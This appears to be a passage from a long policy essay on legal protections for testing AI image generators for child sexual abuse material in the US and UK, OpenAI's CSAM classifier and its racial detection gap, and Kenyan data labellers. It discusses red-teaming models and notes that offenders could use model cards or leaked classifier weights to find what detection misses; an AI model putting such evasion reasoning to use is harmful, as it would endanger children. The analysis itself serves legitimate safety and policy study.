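Congress could instead authorise a few vetted institutions to test models for everyone, which Kale and colleagues also recommend. Fewer people would then handle illegal images, but companies would have to wait for outside results, much as Thorn's engineers do now. Britain has chosen to authorise particular testers.

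### State exemptions and company promises

Some states have already acted. Mithani reports that Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM. The exemption binds state prosecutors but not federal ones, because a state cannot excuse anyone from a federal crime. The federal law, Section 2252A, covers almost any digital CSAM image. It applies if the image has travelled between states or countries, including by computer, or if its maker used materials that had. A tester who never left Arkansas but used a computer with foreign parts could probably still face federal prosecution.

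A federal safe harbour that covered only federal charges would leave testers exposed to state charges. By August 2025, according to figures that OpenAI cites, 45 states had laws against AI-made or computer-edited CSAM. Congress could prevent this by covering state courts too, as it did in the REPORT Act. That Act protects NCMEC's contractors from claims and charges in "any Federal or State court", provided they encrypt the files, limit staff access and pass a yearly security audit. The contractors lose that protection if they are negligent.

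AI companies can also promise not to take action against researchers who test their products, but this addresses a different problem. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies' terms of service and enforcement discourage good-faith research, and propose that companies commit to protecting it. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for such protection in March 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

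A company can promise not to sue a researcher or close their account, but it cannot waive the government's right to prosecute or a victim's right to sue. Such a promise might have spared Mark Russo, the developer whose Google account was suspended over NudeNet, months without his email.

### Two bills in Congress

The *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) would give NIST a year to publish a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting CSAM in training data crawled from the web. The National Science Foundation would support research on better methods. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the bill in July 2025, and PolicySoup's *S. 2381 (119th) Passage Likelihood* listed it in the Senate Commerce Committee as of July 2026.

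Developers and data collectors who followed the framework would get limited protection from lawsuits over this work, unless they acted recklessly, maliciously or with gross negligence. Senator Cornyn's office, in *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), says the aim is to ensure that companies acting in good faith "aren't legally punished" for accidentally handling CSAM.

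The wording of the bill may not achieve that. It bars any "cause of action", a term that normally refers to civil suits, whereas the REPORT Act explicitly names a "civil claim or criminal charge". If the PROACTIV bill bars only civil suits, a developer that scanned its data exactly as NIST advised would still depend on prosecutors choosing not to charge it. The bill also would not require developers to scan their data. It would not set a standard of accuracy that might have prevented Amazon's false reports, though NIST could recommend one.

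The *Safe Cloud Storage Act* has gone further. It would protect cloud companies that store abuse images for police and prosecutors. Senator Blackburn's office, in *Blackburn, Klobuchar Bill to Strengthen Investigation of Child Exploitation Passes Senate*, describes it as extending the REPORT Act's protection for NCMEC contractors to police contractors. According to BillTrack50, the conditions include encryption, minimal staff access, yearly audits and, unless the parties agree otherwise, storage within the United States. A vendor would also have to tell the Justice Department about its contracts and keep the evidence safe even if a customer broke its contract.

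The bill reached the House on 21 May 2026, and BillTrack50 lists its last action that day as "Held at the desk", meaning that the House had not sent it to a committee. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

Neither bill would protect red teaming or settle whether a company may train a detector on the images it keeps. The cloud storage bill might help with detectors indirectly, because police forces that train them need secure storage. But the bill covers storage for investigations, so a vendor training a detector on the same files for the police would need some other legal protection.

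## The United Kingdom's legal defence for authorised testers

The United States has no safe harbour for people who test image generators for CSAM, but Britain has begun to create one. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. It creates an offence aimed at software built to produce CSAM, and it allows ministers to give chosen people a legal defence when they test whether a model can produce such material. The testing provisions took effect on 29 June, but testers in Britain have no new protection until ministers make regulations under them.

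### What British law already allowed

English law treats a realistic computer-made image of child abuse, called a pseudo-photograph, much like a photograph. Possessing or making one is an offence, and making includes downloading or copying. A person with a legitimate reason for possessing an image has a defence, but that defence does not cover making one. Since 2003, people have also had a defence if they can prove that they needed to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

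The IWF's analysts must copy abuse images to do their work. A memorandum of understanding between the Crown Prosecution Service and police chiefs, first agreed in 2004, sets out how police and prosecutors should judge whether someone who handles images for this kind of work was really acting against crime. For instance, they should check whether the person reported the material promptly and kept it secure. The memorandum does not give anyone immunity.

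The memorandum suits a hotline that deals with images already in circulation, but testing an image generator may create new ones. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) said legal restrictions made AI products hard to test because testers who inadvertently created criminal imagery might commit an offence. A tester could argue that the work helped to prevent crime, but would find out whether a court agreed only after being charged.

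Britain's Child Abuse Image Database, which the Home Office launched in 2014, holds images seized by police forces, along with their hashes and grades of severity. When officers seize another device, hash matching spares them from viewing and grading known images again. The database is also used to build detection tools. The IWF has turned images from it into hashes for companies to use, and the Home Office has used it to develop software that helps officers grade new images. Developers have no general right to a copy, so a company that wants to train on these images has to work with the state.

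### The offence of making or possessing an image-generator

Section 72 of the Act makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", which is anything made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse (CSA) images or for helping someone to create them. The definition includes programs, services and information in electronic form, so it should cover both a file of model weights and a website that runs the model for paying users. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Sections 73 and 74 create matching offences in Northern Ireland and Scotland.

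The scope of the offence depends largely on the words "made or adapted for use". Someone who further trains an open image model on CSAM has plainly adapted it to produce such material. A company whose general-purpose generator can produce CSAM because its safeguards are weak has probably not committed the offence, since it made the product for other purposes.

People charged with possession or supply have a defence if they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what the thing was. People charged with possession also have a defence if someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. There are also defences for acts done to prevent or investigate crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for Ofcom and people helping it with its online safety work.

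None of these expressly covers a company or charity that wants to examine a suspect model. According to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the testing power would let ministers permit relevant organisations to possess such generators for purposes such as finding out what the models can do.

### How the testing power works

The power is in section 111, and section 112 lists the offences it covers. Suppose the IWF wants to find out whether a new image generator can be made to produce CSAM. Four things have to happen before its staff are protected:

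1. The Secretary of State, a title that several senior ministers hold, drafts regulations creating the defence. Before making them, the minister must consult the Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice on matters within their responsibility.
2. Both Houses of Parliament approve the draft.
3. The Secretary of State authorises the IWF to carry out "technology testing activities", perhaps with conditions and a fee.
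4. The IWF's staff keep their work within the authorisation and the Act's definition of testing.

That definition covers anything done "in the course of, or in connection with" testing technology for either of two purposes. The first is to investigate whether somebody may have made or adapted the technology to create prohibited material, as with a model found on an offender's computer. The second is to test whether the technology may be used to create such material, as with an ordinary commercial generator. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* describes tests of models before their release, but section 111 has no such limit, so an authorised tester could examine a model that millions of people already use.

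Prohibited material means anything that can give rise to an offence on the list in section 112. For England and Wales, the list is as follows:

| Subject | Offences for which ministers may create a defence |
|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse | Making, showing, distributing or possessing indecent photographs of children; possessing other prohibited images of children, such as drawings; the new image-generator offence; possessing a "paedophile manual" |
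| Extreme pornography | Possessing extreme pornographic images; possessing or publishing pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation |
| Intimate images of adults | Sharing such an image without consent; creating a fake one; asking somebody to create one |
| Other | Publishing an obscene article; sending indecent messages over a public network |

The offence concerning manuals extends the power to chatbots that write text. The government's original clause had covered only tests for CSAM. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, says the wider power would let people test, for example, whether a chatbot gives advice on grooming techniques.

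Since the list includes showing and distributing images, regulations could allow a tester to show a result to a colleague. An American who did this would lose the defence for possessing one or two images. The authorisation would still have to cover everyone who handles the result. If the IWF sent an image to an unauthorised developer, the developer might have no defence for holding it. A cloud company that stored the image could have the same problem. Testers may therefore have to report their results in words and scores, and run models on their own machines.

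The list also has gaps. Section 99 of the Act makes it an offence to make or supply tools for creating fake intimate images, often called nudification tools. As of 25 August 2026, the list did not include this offence. A tester who modified a model to see how easily its safeguards could be removed might be accused of adapting such a tool. The lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland are shorter, and Northern Ireland's includes no offence about intimate images of adults.

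Two of the three pornography offences in the Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) were also missing from the list. One concerns sex between relatives, and the other adults pretending to be under 16. A test for CSAM could easily produce a realistic picture that falls under the second. The tester could still argue that they had a legitimate reason for possessing it, which is a defence to both offences. Ministers can close these gaps by amending the list through regulations, again with Parliament's approval.

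### Why ministers left the details to regulations

The Act does not specify who may test, how many images they may create or how they must store them. The Home Office explains why in the *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, dated 12 November 2025. It expected the conditions to be technical and AI to change quickly, so rules written into an Act might soon be out of date. It also expected the group of testers to change, and wanted to authorise new ones promptly to avoid a gap in testing. The department said it needed time to work out detailed requirements because the underlying offences are so serious.

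Under section 111, regulations may cover:

- conditions on an authorisation, which ministers can write into the regulations or set case by case
- changing, suspending or withdrawing an authorisation
- penalties for breaking a condition, including new criminal offences punishable by a fine
- fees to recover what the government spends on running the scheme

The UK Government memorandum says that the government was still considering other ways to deal with testers who seriously break safety conditions, but that ministers wanted to keep the option of a criminal offence. A tester who breaks a condition may risk more than a fine, because if the regulations make the defence depend on obeying the conditions, the tester could be prosecuted for making the image itself. Section 111 also leaves open whether testers would have to prove that they kept to their authorisation or prosecutors would have to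 prove that the testers did not, which could matter a great deal to an employee deciding whether to take part.

The arguments for flexibility are good, particularly for technical conditions, but weaker for basic questions that will not change with each new model, such as whether a tester may keep the images. Parliament can normally accept or reject regulations but not amend them. It will have no vote on individual authorisations, which the Home Office compares to a contractual or regulatory process. The memorandum also acknowledges the "Henry VIII nature" of the power to change the list of offences, meaning that it lets ministers alter an Act of Parliament without a new Act.

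### What is in force

The Act's testing power took effect before the offence it was partly meant to accompany.

| Provision | Position |
|---|---|
| Power to create the testing defence (sections 111 and 112) | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Offence of making or supplying nudification tools (section 99) | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| CSA image-generator offences (sections 72 to 74) | Not in force on 25 August 2026 |
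| Three pornography offences in England and Wales | In force since 6 November 2026 |

Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the testing power came into force automatically two months after Royal Assent. The Secretary of State chooses when the image-generator offences begin in England and Wales, the Department of Justice chooses for Northern Ireland, and the Scottish Ministers choose for Scotland, so the offences could begin at different times. The images these generators produce are already illegal.

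As of early November 2026, ministers do not appear to have made any regulations under section 111 or authorised anyone to test. The organisations most often named as future testers, including the IWF, therefore still depend on the older defences and on prosecutors' discretion.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* said the technology and home secretaries would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as testers. The Home Office memorandum says ministers could also authorise their own officials. In the House of Lords committee debate on 27 November 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the minister argued that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" when testing. The minister said the defence could help a company find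 its models' weaknesses and "design out harmful outputs".

The IWF welcomed the proposal. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that the IWF had recorded 426 AI-related abuse cases so far in 2025, up from 199 in 2024, and that its chief executive thought testing could make products safer before launch. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, also welcomed the reform but said testing should be mandatory.

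Govender's criticism is strong, because section 111 allows testing without requiring it, and the scheme gives a careless company little reason to join. A developer that volunteers may have to pay a fee, accept inspections and risk a fine if its staff break a condition. It may also discover a fault that it has to fix. Developers can avoid all of this by not applying, and the new image-generator offence probably does not apply to them either if their product is a general-purpose generator.

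As in the United States, however, a lawful way of testing has to come before any duty to test. Such a duty could also lead many companies to create illegal images, including small companies with little experience of storing them safely. Parliament could avoid much of this by requiring developers to submit their models to an authorised body such as the IWF. That body would need access to models that companies do not release publicly, and section 111 does not oblige anyone to provide it.

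The defence also does not protect testers from prosecution under foreign law, because ministers can create defences only to the British offences on the list. Most of the leading AI developers are American, and an engineer in California who joined a British test could still face prosecution in the United States. An American company that wants its model tested under the scheme may therefore have to give British testers a copy to run in Britain.

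### Keeping the images and training on them

A successful test leaves the tester with an illegal image, and section 111 does not specify what should happen to it. The government's original clause would have let ministers authorise "the retention of information" in connection with tests, but the government dropped that phrase when it replaced the clause with the wider one in November 2025.

The change probably lets a tester keep an image for a while, because possession offences are on the list and "in connection with" is a broad phrase. A tester needs time to confirm what the image shows, work out which safeguard failed and perhaps have a second person check the result. Ministers could use the conditions to set a time limit, require encryption and restrict who sees the image. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports plans for an expert group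 that would protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support the wellbeing of researchers, who could find the testing distressing.

Training a safety classifier on the images is much harder to fit within the section, because the activity must be connected with finding out whether a technology can create prohibited material. A company that trains a classifier already knows that its model can, and wants to build something else. The section refers only to investigating and testing. The company might argue that improving a safeguard is the natural result of a test, but a cautious lawyer would be unlikely to let engineers rely on that broader reading when a mistake could be a serious crime.

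Companies can still improve their products without keeping the images. If a tester records which requests got past the safeguards, engineers can block similar requests, adjust the model and ask for another test. They could also use the results to decide what to remove from the next model's training data. This would deliver much of what the minister promised the Lords. It would help less with classifiers that examine finished images, because those have to learn what the images look like.

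Demand for such classifiers is likely to grow. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that Ofcom will require large platforms to detect CSAM in publicly shared content, including material nobody has seen or hashed before. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Hash matching cannot detect new material, so platforms will need classifiers trained on real examples.

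Letting testers train on their results would provide some training examples, but it would also give them a reason to generate more images than the test requires and to keep collections that could leak. It would be safer for testers to transfer any images useful for training to the IWF or the Child Abuse Image Database, then delete all their own copies. Developers could then have classifiers trained and evaluated there without holding the files. The regulations would need to expressly authorise the transfer.

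### When a provider is liable for what users make

Authorisation would protect a developer's staff while they look for faults, but it would not decide whether the developer is responsible when a user exploits one. In a January 2026 study of German law, Anamaria Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that when a user generates CSAM, criminal liability may extend to people responsible for the model, including independent developers, researchers and company representatives. Their liability may depend on the kind of image, the model's intended purpose and the provider's content moderation policies.

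Britain's image-generator offence depends mainly on what the tool was made or adapted to do, so weak moderation alone is unlikely to make a general-purpose provider guilty. The offence covering nudification tools is closer to the German analysis. A provider charged with that offence has a defence if it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to create intimate images without consent. Test results would be useful evidence of those steps, so the nudification offence gives providers a reason to test their tools that the image-generator offence does not.

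## OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a CSAM classifier that it had trained on real abuse images with help from NCMEC. OpenAI (2026) also published the classifier's model card, a document explaining how developers built a model, what it is for and how well it performs. Model cards are common for chatbots, but this was the first for a CSAM classifier, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, a partner in the launch that makes free safety software.

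Platforms already used a few classifiers to find previously unidentified abuse images, but the makers published little about how well the classifiers worked. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcome OpenAI's disclosure. They are not neutral, since one of the five, Camille François, works at ROOST, and she and two of the others had already campaigned for such cards. They still draw attention to the card's most troubling result, a much lower detection rate for images of Black children.

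### Where the training images came from

OpenAI had previously relied on other organisations' tools. Its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes matching uploads against hashes of known images and using Thorn's classifier to look for new ones. To train its own classifier, OpenAI needed abuse images. Its partnership with NCMEC gave it what Rodriguez and colleagues call "access-controlled data from past cases", which it used for training and evaluation.

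The images that OpenAI finds on its own services would have been a legally riskier source, because federal law does not clearly let a provider train on the files it keeps after reporting them. Hotlines such as NCMEC are allowed to train detectors on CSAM, so working through one reduces a developer's legal risk. But the partnership alone does not exempt a company's staff from the law on possession, so their legal exposure depends partly on whose computers hold the files and who can open them.

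OpenAI's card has separate headings for data handling, dataset composition and duplicate removal. Rodriguez and colleagues call its information on the training and evaluation data "basic details", but find substantial detail on the trade-off between precision and recall. A company can safely publish a score, but a close description of the images might reveal something about a past case or a victim.

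"Access-controlled" means only that someone decided who could use the data. Engineers might be able to view the images, or they might only be able to submit programs and receive results. The second arrangement is much safer for both the engineers and the people shown. Deletion is also difficult because training software often makes working copies and backups, and a promise to delete the images has to cover those too.

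### Why duplicates inflate the scores

Abuse images circulate in many copies, some resized or compressed, and they often belong to a series showing the same child in the same room. If developers split a collection of these images at random into training and test sets, copies of many training images end up in the test set. The model can classify those copies correctly because it has memorised the originals, so its score overstates how well it will recognise abuse that does not appear in the training data.

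Suppose a test set holds 1,000 abuse images, 400 of which have near copies in the training set. A model that recognises 99% of those 400 and 70% of the 600 new images will catch 396 + 420 = 816, and its developers will report a recall of about 82%. The high recall on copied images would help a platform little, because hash matching already catches most copies. Platforms need a classifier for new images, and this model's recall on those is 70%.

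Perceptual hashes can find most near copies, but not a second photograph taken a minute later. The strictest method is to put every picture from one case, or every picture of one child, on the same side of the division. This requires developers to know which files belong together, and a hotline with records of past cases is more likely to know that than a company with separate uploads.

### What the classifier did on real uploads

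OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images uploaded by users. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), it estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number that show abuse. Images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to show abuse as those flagged by the existing tool.

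The two results describe the same improvement. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 showed abuse, its precision was 20%. The new classifier would flag 520 images, including about the same 200, for a precision of 38%. Reviewers would see 480 fewer harmless pictures. The figures also imply that the old tool's precision was at most about 52%, since otherwise the new one could not have found as much abuse with so few flags. The old tool was probably Thorn's classifier, which OpenAI was using a year earlier.

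The comparison does not measure either tool's recall. OpenAI has said that its experts review uploads only when a classifier flags potential abuse, so nobody reviews or counts an image that both tools miss. The company could have people check a random sample of unflagged uploads, but abuse images are so rare that even a large sample might contain none. Measuring recall therefore requires a test set of images that experts have already labelled, such as NCMEC's.

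Precision has the opposite problem, because a test set tends to exaggerate it. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

| | Abuse images | Other images | Correct flags | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, half of it abuse images | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 98.9% |
| Live uploads, one in 1,000 an abuse image | 100 | 99,900 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |

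The classifier is equally good in both rows. Only the proportion of abuse images differs, as in Amazon's scan. A platform that uses hash matching first will have an even lower proportion, because the matching removes known images before the classifier runs.

The harmless images may also be harder to classify in live use. A test set might contain adult pornography and ordinary family photographs, while real users also upload medical pictures, cartoons and photographs of toddlers in the bath. And if the abuse images in a test set all came from case files and the harmless ones from the web, a model could partly tell them apart by differences in compression or picture quality. This would not work on a platform where every image arrives by the same route. ROOST notes that OpenAI warns in the card about the gap between the two kinds of precision, which a platform needs to know about to work out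 how many reviewers to hire.

### What partner testing found

Three companies tried the classifier before its release, and each reported a different measure, according to Newsroom America. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video generators, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new child sexual abuse material. The other 28% were not necessarily all false alarms, since some may have been known images or ones the reviewers could not judge. The 72% figure also excludes lower-confidence flags, which are normally wrong more often.

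At invideo AI, which makes video software, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That rate is a weak guide to precision because a ban depends on the company's rules and what else it knows about the user. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This figure measures recall, which can be high simply because a classifier flags a lot of drawings.

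The three tests suggest that the classifier is useful outside OpenAI, but none gives both precision and recall for the same images. OpenAI's partners ran the tests, and the results come from OpenAI's announcement.

### Lower detection rates for Black children

OpenAI reported the classifier's results by estimated age, race and sex. Its main signal flagged 61.3% of the abuse images of children tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed 38.7% of the images of children tagged as Black, roughly two and a half to four times the miss rate for the other groups.

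Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps. Even if the test set held only 100 abuse images tagged as Black, the sampling error would be about 10 percentage points in either direction, and the smallest gap is 23 points. The racial tags are a bigger source of doubt because they are estimates and, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, American racial categories do not measure what people look like. Other possible causes include a shortage of training images of Black children, lower-quality photographs or less consistent labels.

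Older research by Laranjeira and colleagues shows how a shortage could arise. The people in the Brazilian police dataset they studied were overwhelmingly light-skinned, although the most commonly reported victims of sexual abuse in Brazil were black and brown girls aged 8 to 14. Seized images are therefore not a fair sample of abused children. A classifier trained on them may work worst for the children most at risk, even if its developers add no bias of their own.

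Each remedy has a drawback. Lowering the threshold for all images would catch more abuse of Black children but also send reviewers more harmless pictures. Setting a separate threshold for each race would require software to guess the race of everyone in every upload. Training on more images of Black victims might work best, but it would make further use of the records of those children's abuse.

Other makers of CSAM classifiers do not publish comparable figures, so nobody can tell whether theirs do better. Rodriguez and colleagues cite earlier work that found racial disparities in text moderation and image filtering, and other work suggesting that transparency has reduced racial bias in image recognition. They expect OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement.

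According to ROOST, OpenAI also acknowledges in the card that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children. This limitation is serious because a very young child cannot tell anyone about the abuse, and a photograph may be the only evidence that reaches the police. OpenAI has tested the classifier on photographs and AI-made images, but not on video. The classifier gives a separate signal for whether an image may be AI-made, which could help police decide whether they are looking for a real child.

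Kale, Portnoff and colleagues warn in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that openness can also help offenders, who may use model cards to find systems with weak protection. The risk from publishing group averages seems small, since an average does not reveal whether a particular picture will pass. Keeping the averages secret would leave platforms unaware of a fault that they could partly correct with more human review.

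### Who can use it, and on what terms

OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations that apply and are approved. According to ROOST, applicants must have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. ROOST's tool, Coop, does both for free, so a small company can meet these conditions without building its own system, though it still needs reviewers who can cope with seeing the flagged images.

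Developers send each image to OpenAI's servers and receive scores. They do not get the model's weights, so they cannot run it themselves. OpenAI instructs developers never to submit known CSAM. A platform should therefore check its uploads against hash lists first, report any matches and send only the unmatched images to the classifier.

The ban makes sense, since there is no reason to send another copy of a known abuse image across the internet. But it also makes the classifier hard to test independently, because measuring recall requires images that experts have already confirmed as abuse, and nobody may submit those. To run such a test, NCMEC or another authorised body would need a special arrangement or a copy of the model on its own computers. In the card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks for CSAM detectors, and such an arrangement would be a practical way to begin.

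The conditions are easier for a platform to meet than for a researcher. Someone like Mark Russo, who wanted to test an app on NudeNet, would have to set up a review process and a reporting route before checking any files. A dataset host could do this once for all its users.

The other main classifiers for new abuse images also come from a few suppliers. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API, which ranks images by how urgently a person should review them. It also advises developers to keep people involved in decisions and make sure they understand the limits of automated systems.

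### What could go wrong if the weights spread

Because the classifier runs on OpenAI's servers, the company can limit how often a customer runs it, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. Someone with the weights could run it privately as often as they liked. An offender could check which images it misses, or use it to pick out abuse material instead of blocking it. OpenAI could not take the weights back, just as LAION could not recall the copies of its dataset.

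The weights might also contain traces of the training images. The risk is much smaller than with an image generator, but researchers cannot easily rule it out. Laranjeira and colleagues consider it essential to keep models trained on abuse images private, to protect the children shown and prevent further exploitation.

Wider access would still have benefits. With the weights, a platform could check private pictures without sending them to another company, and an auditor could run thousands of tests without asking OpenAI's permission. A messaging app could run the check on a user's phone, though anyone determined enough could then extract the model from the app. Giving the weights to a few hotlines and auditors would allow independent tests at much lower risk than a public release, but each recipient would need to guard the weights nearly as carefully as the abuse images.

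### Building a detector without abuse images

Most researchers have instead combined an age estimator with a pornography detector and trained both on lawful pictures. The two models' errors compound, so if each correctly handles 90% of abuse images and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will catch only 81%. Nudity is also an unreliable sign of abuse, because abusive images may contain none and a picture of a naked toddler on a beach is usually a family photograph. Age is hard to estimate when a face is hidden, so one project reviewed by Laranjeira and colleagues covered the eyes in some of its training pictures.

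Human experts also use other evidence. Those interviewed in a study that Laranjeira and colleagues discuss looked at the surroundings, including whether there were toys in the room. A model trained directly on abuse images could learn such clues without anyone having to think of them first. Laranjeira and colleagues list one project that trained a model this way in 2018, but most of the field used only age and nudity.

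Using lawful pictures of children also raises a problem of consent. One group built an age-estimation collection with about 24,000 images of minors, taken from existing datasets and public search engines. Laranjeira and colleagues object that collecting children's pictures this way falls short of UNICEF's standards for responsible data. Another group took more than 19,000 children's faces from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, under licences that permit reuse, but parents who chose those licences probably did not expect the pictures to be used for abuse detection.

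Researchers can also have the police run their code on real abuse images. This keeps the files in one place, but it is slow, and researchers cannot look at the failures themselves, as Thorn's engineers have found with their partners.

Laranjeira and colleagues tried to reduce that disadvantage by publishing statistics about data that nobody else may see. They ran existing models over the police dataset to record features of each image, such as the objects it contained, how pornographic it appeared, and how bright and sharp it was. Readers could learn how brightness varied with pornography score, but could not look up any single image. The statistics supported the view that abuse images are usually taken indoors, and they showed the shortage of dark-skinned people. The researchers acknowledge that the automatic measurements are noisy, but developers could use a similar table for NCMEC's data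 to spot a racial gap before training.

### Accuracy and the concentration of access

Kale and colleagues argue that accurate classifiers need data from real offenders, because substitutes may not reflect how offenders behave. That is plausible, especially for ambiguous images, but nobody has shown how large the advantage is. OpenAI's comparison does not show it either. If the old tool was Thorn's, both classifiers had learned from real abuse images, so the 48% reduction in flags reflects a better model or more suitable data rather than the value of using abuse images at all.

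NCMEC could measure the difference in accuracy without releasing any images, by running two detectors on the same hidden test set, one trained on abuse images and the other only on lawful pictures. ROOST has begun independent research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools, led by Rebecca Portnoff, one of Kale's co-authors, and this comparison would be a valuable part of it. A difference of two percentage points would be a poor reason to give more companies access to abuse images, while a difference of 20 would mean that detectors built from lawful data were missing a great many new images.

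If real images do prove necessary, only the few organisations that can get access to them will be able to build good detectors. A new company will not be able to compete with OpenAI, Thorn or Google by working harder on public data. Relying on a few suppliers also spreads their mistakes. If most platforms used OpenAI's classifier at the same threshold, a picture it missed on one of them would get through on nearly all of them, most often when the picture was of a Black child.

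Giving more companies copies of the data would increase competition but put the victims at greater risk, since every additional copy could leak. It would be better to keep the images at NCMEC and let more developers bring their software there, on the same terms as OpenAI. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as Britain's Child Abuse Image Database, to perform quite differently. Platforms that combined classifiers from two sources might therefore catch images that one classifier alone would miss. NCMEC would need secure computers and more technical staff, which the companies that benefit could pay for.

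### Whether survivors' consent is needed

The children in NCMEC's case files could not consent to the abuse or to the images, and a child could not meaningfully consent to the training of a classifier either. Some are now adults who could be asked for consent, but others have never been identified.

The main argument for using their images anyway is that doing so may protect other children. A classifier that flags a new photograph can lead police to an unknown victim. It can also reduce the number of people who look at abuse images. Rodriguez and colleagues write that such images revictimise the children each time somebody sees them. If being seen is the main harm, training a classifier without anyone viewing the images adds little harm, and the classifier may prevent many later viewings.

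But using a record of someone's abuse can also wrong that person, even if only a machine processes it. Hany Farid made this objection to NudeNet. It applies less strongly to NCMEC, which holds the images lawfully to fight abuse, than to a dataset scraped from the web. Yet OpenAI is a commercial company, and although it gives the classifier away, it also uses it to protect its own products and reputation.

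Laranjeira and colleagues would let only the police hold abuse images, which is stricter than what NCMEC and OpenAI do. The police could still train detectors on the images. The disagreement is therefore partly about who controls the files, and a developer could satisfy both sides by never receiving them.

Training without consent seems defensible when lawful data would work much less well, the images are used for nothing else, and all the children concerned benefit. Without a direct comparison with lawful data, the need for real images is unproven. The low detection rate for Black children also makes the training harder to justify by its benefits, because a Black survivor's images may have helped to train a classifier that protects other Black children least.

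Contacting every known survivor for permission could be cruel, since some will not want to hear about the images again. NCMEC could instead announce the practice, let survivors opt out through a lawyer or support worker, and include survivors on the panel that approves each project. If a survivor opted out after training, OpenAI could train the next version without their images.

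## The Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for OpenAI

Developers can lawfully hold most of the text they need for a safety classifier, so they can send it to any contractor willing to read it. In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company that employs data labellers in Kenya, Uganda and India. The labels helped train a filter that OpenAI later built into ChatGPT. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME, drew on internal documents, payslips and interviews with four of the workers, who stayed anonymous to protect their livelihoods.

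### The work and the pay

Sama split about three dozen workers in Kenya into three teams, which labelled sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and some described child abuse, murder or torture in graphic detail. Sama disputed much of what the workers told TIME:

| | Workers' accounts and documents | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
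| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

A labeller has just over two minutes to read and classify each passage at 250 passages a shift, and almost eight minutes at 70. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs four minutes for a 1,000-word passage, so workers could have met the highest target only with short passages. Sama would not say which jobs paid close to $3.74 an hour, so the top of its pay range is weak evidence of what ordinary labellers earned.

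Most of the workers were junior labellers, who earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus about $70 a month for handling explicit material and commission for accuracy and speed. This came to between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Minimum wages normally apply before tax, so the gap in pre-tax pay was probably smaller.

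All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse, and told Perrigo, "That was torture." The workers said they rarely saw a counsellor because of the pressure to be productive. Commission for speed would have added to that pressure, since they could not label text while seeing a counsellor.

### The image order that ended the contract

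In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. A billing document shows that Sama delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. The document listed some as "C4", OpenAI's internal label for child sexual abuse. Within weeks, Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months earlier than planned.

Sama said the agreement had not mentioned illegal content and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" covering illegal categories after work had begun. Sama said it stopped the pilot as soon as its East African staff raised concerns, and dismissed people who had not vetted the request properly. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted C4 images or needed them for its filters, and that it could not confirm what the files showed because it had not opened them.

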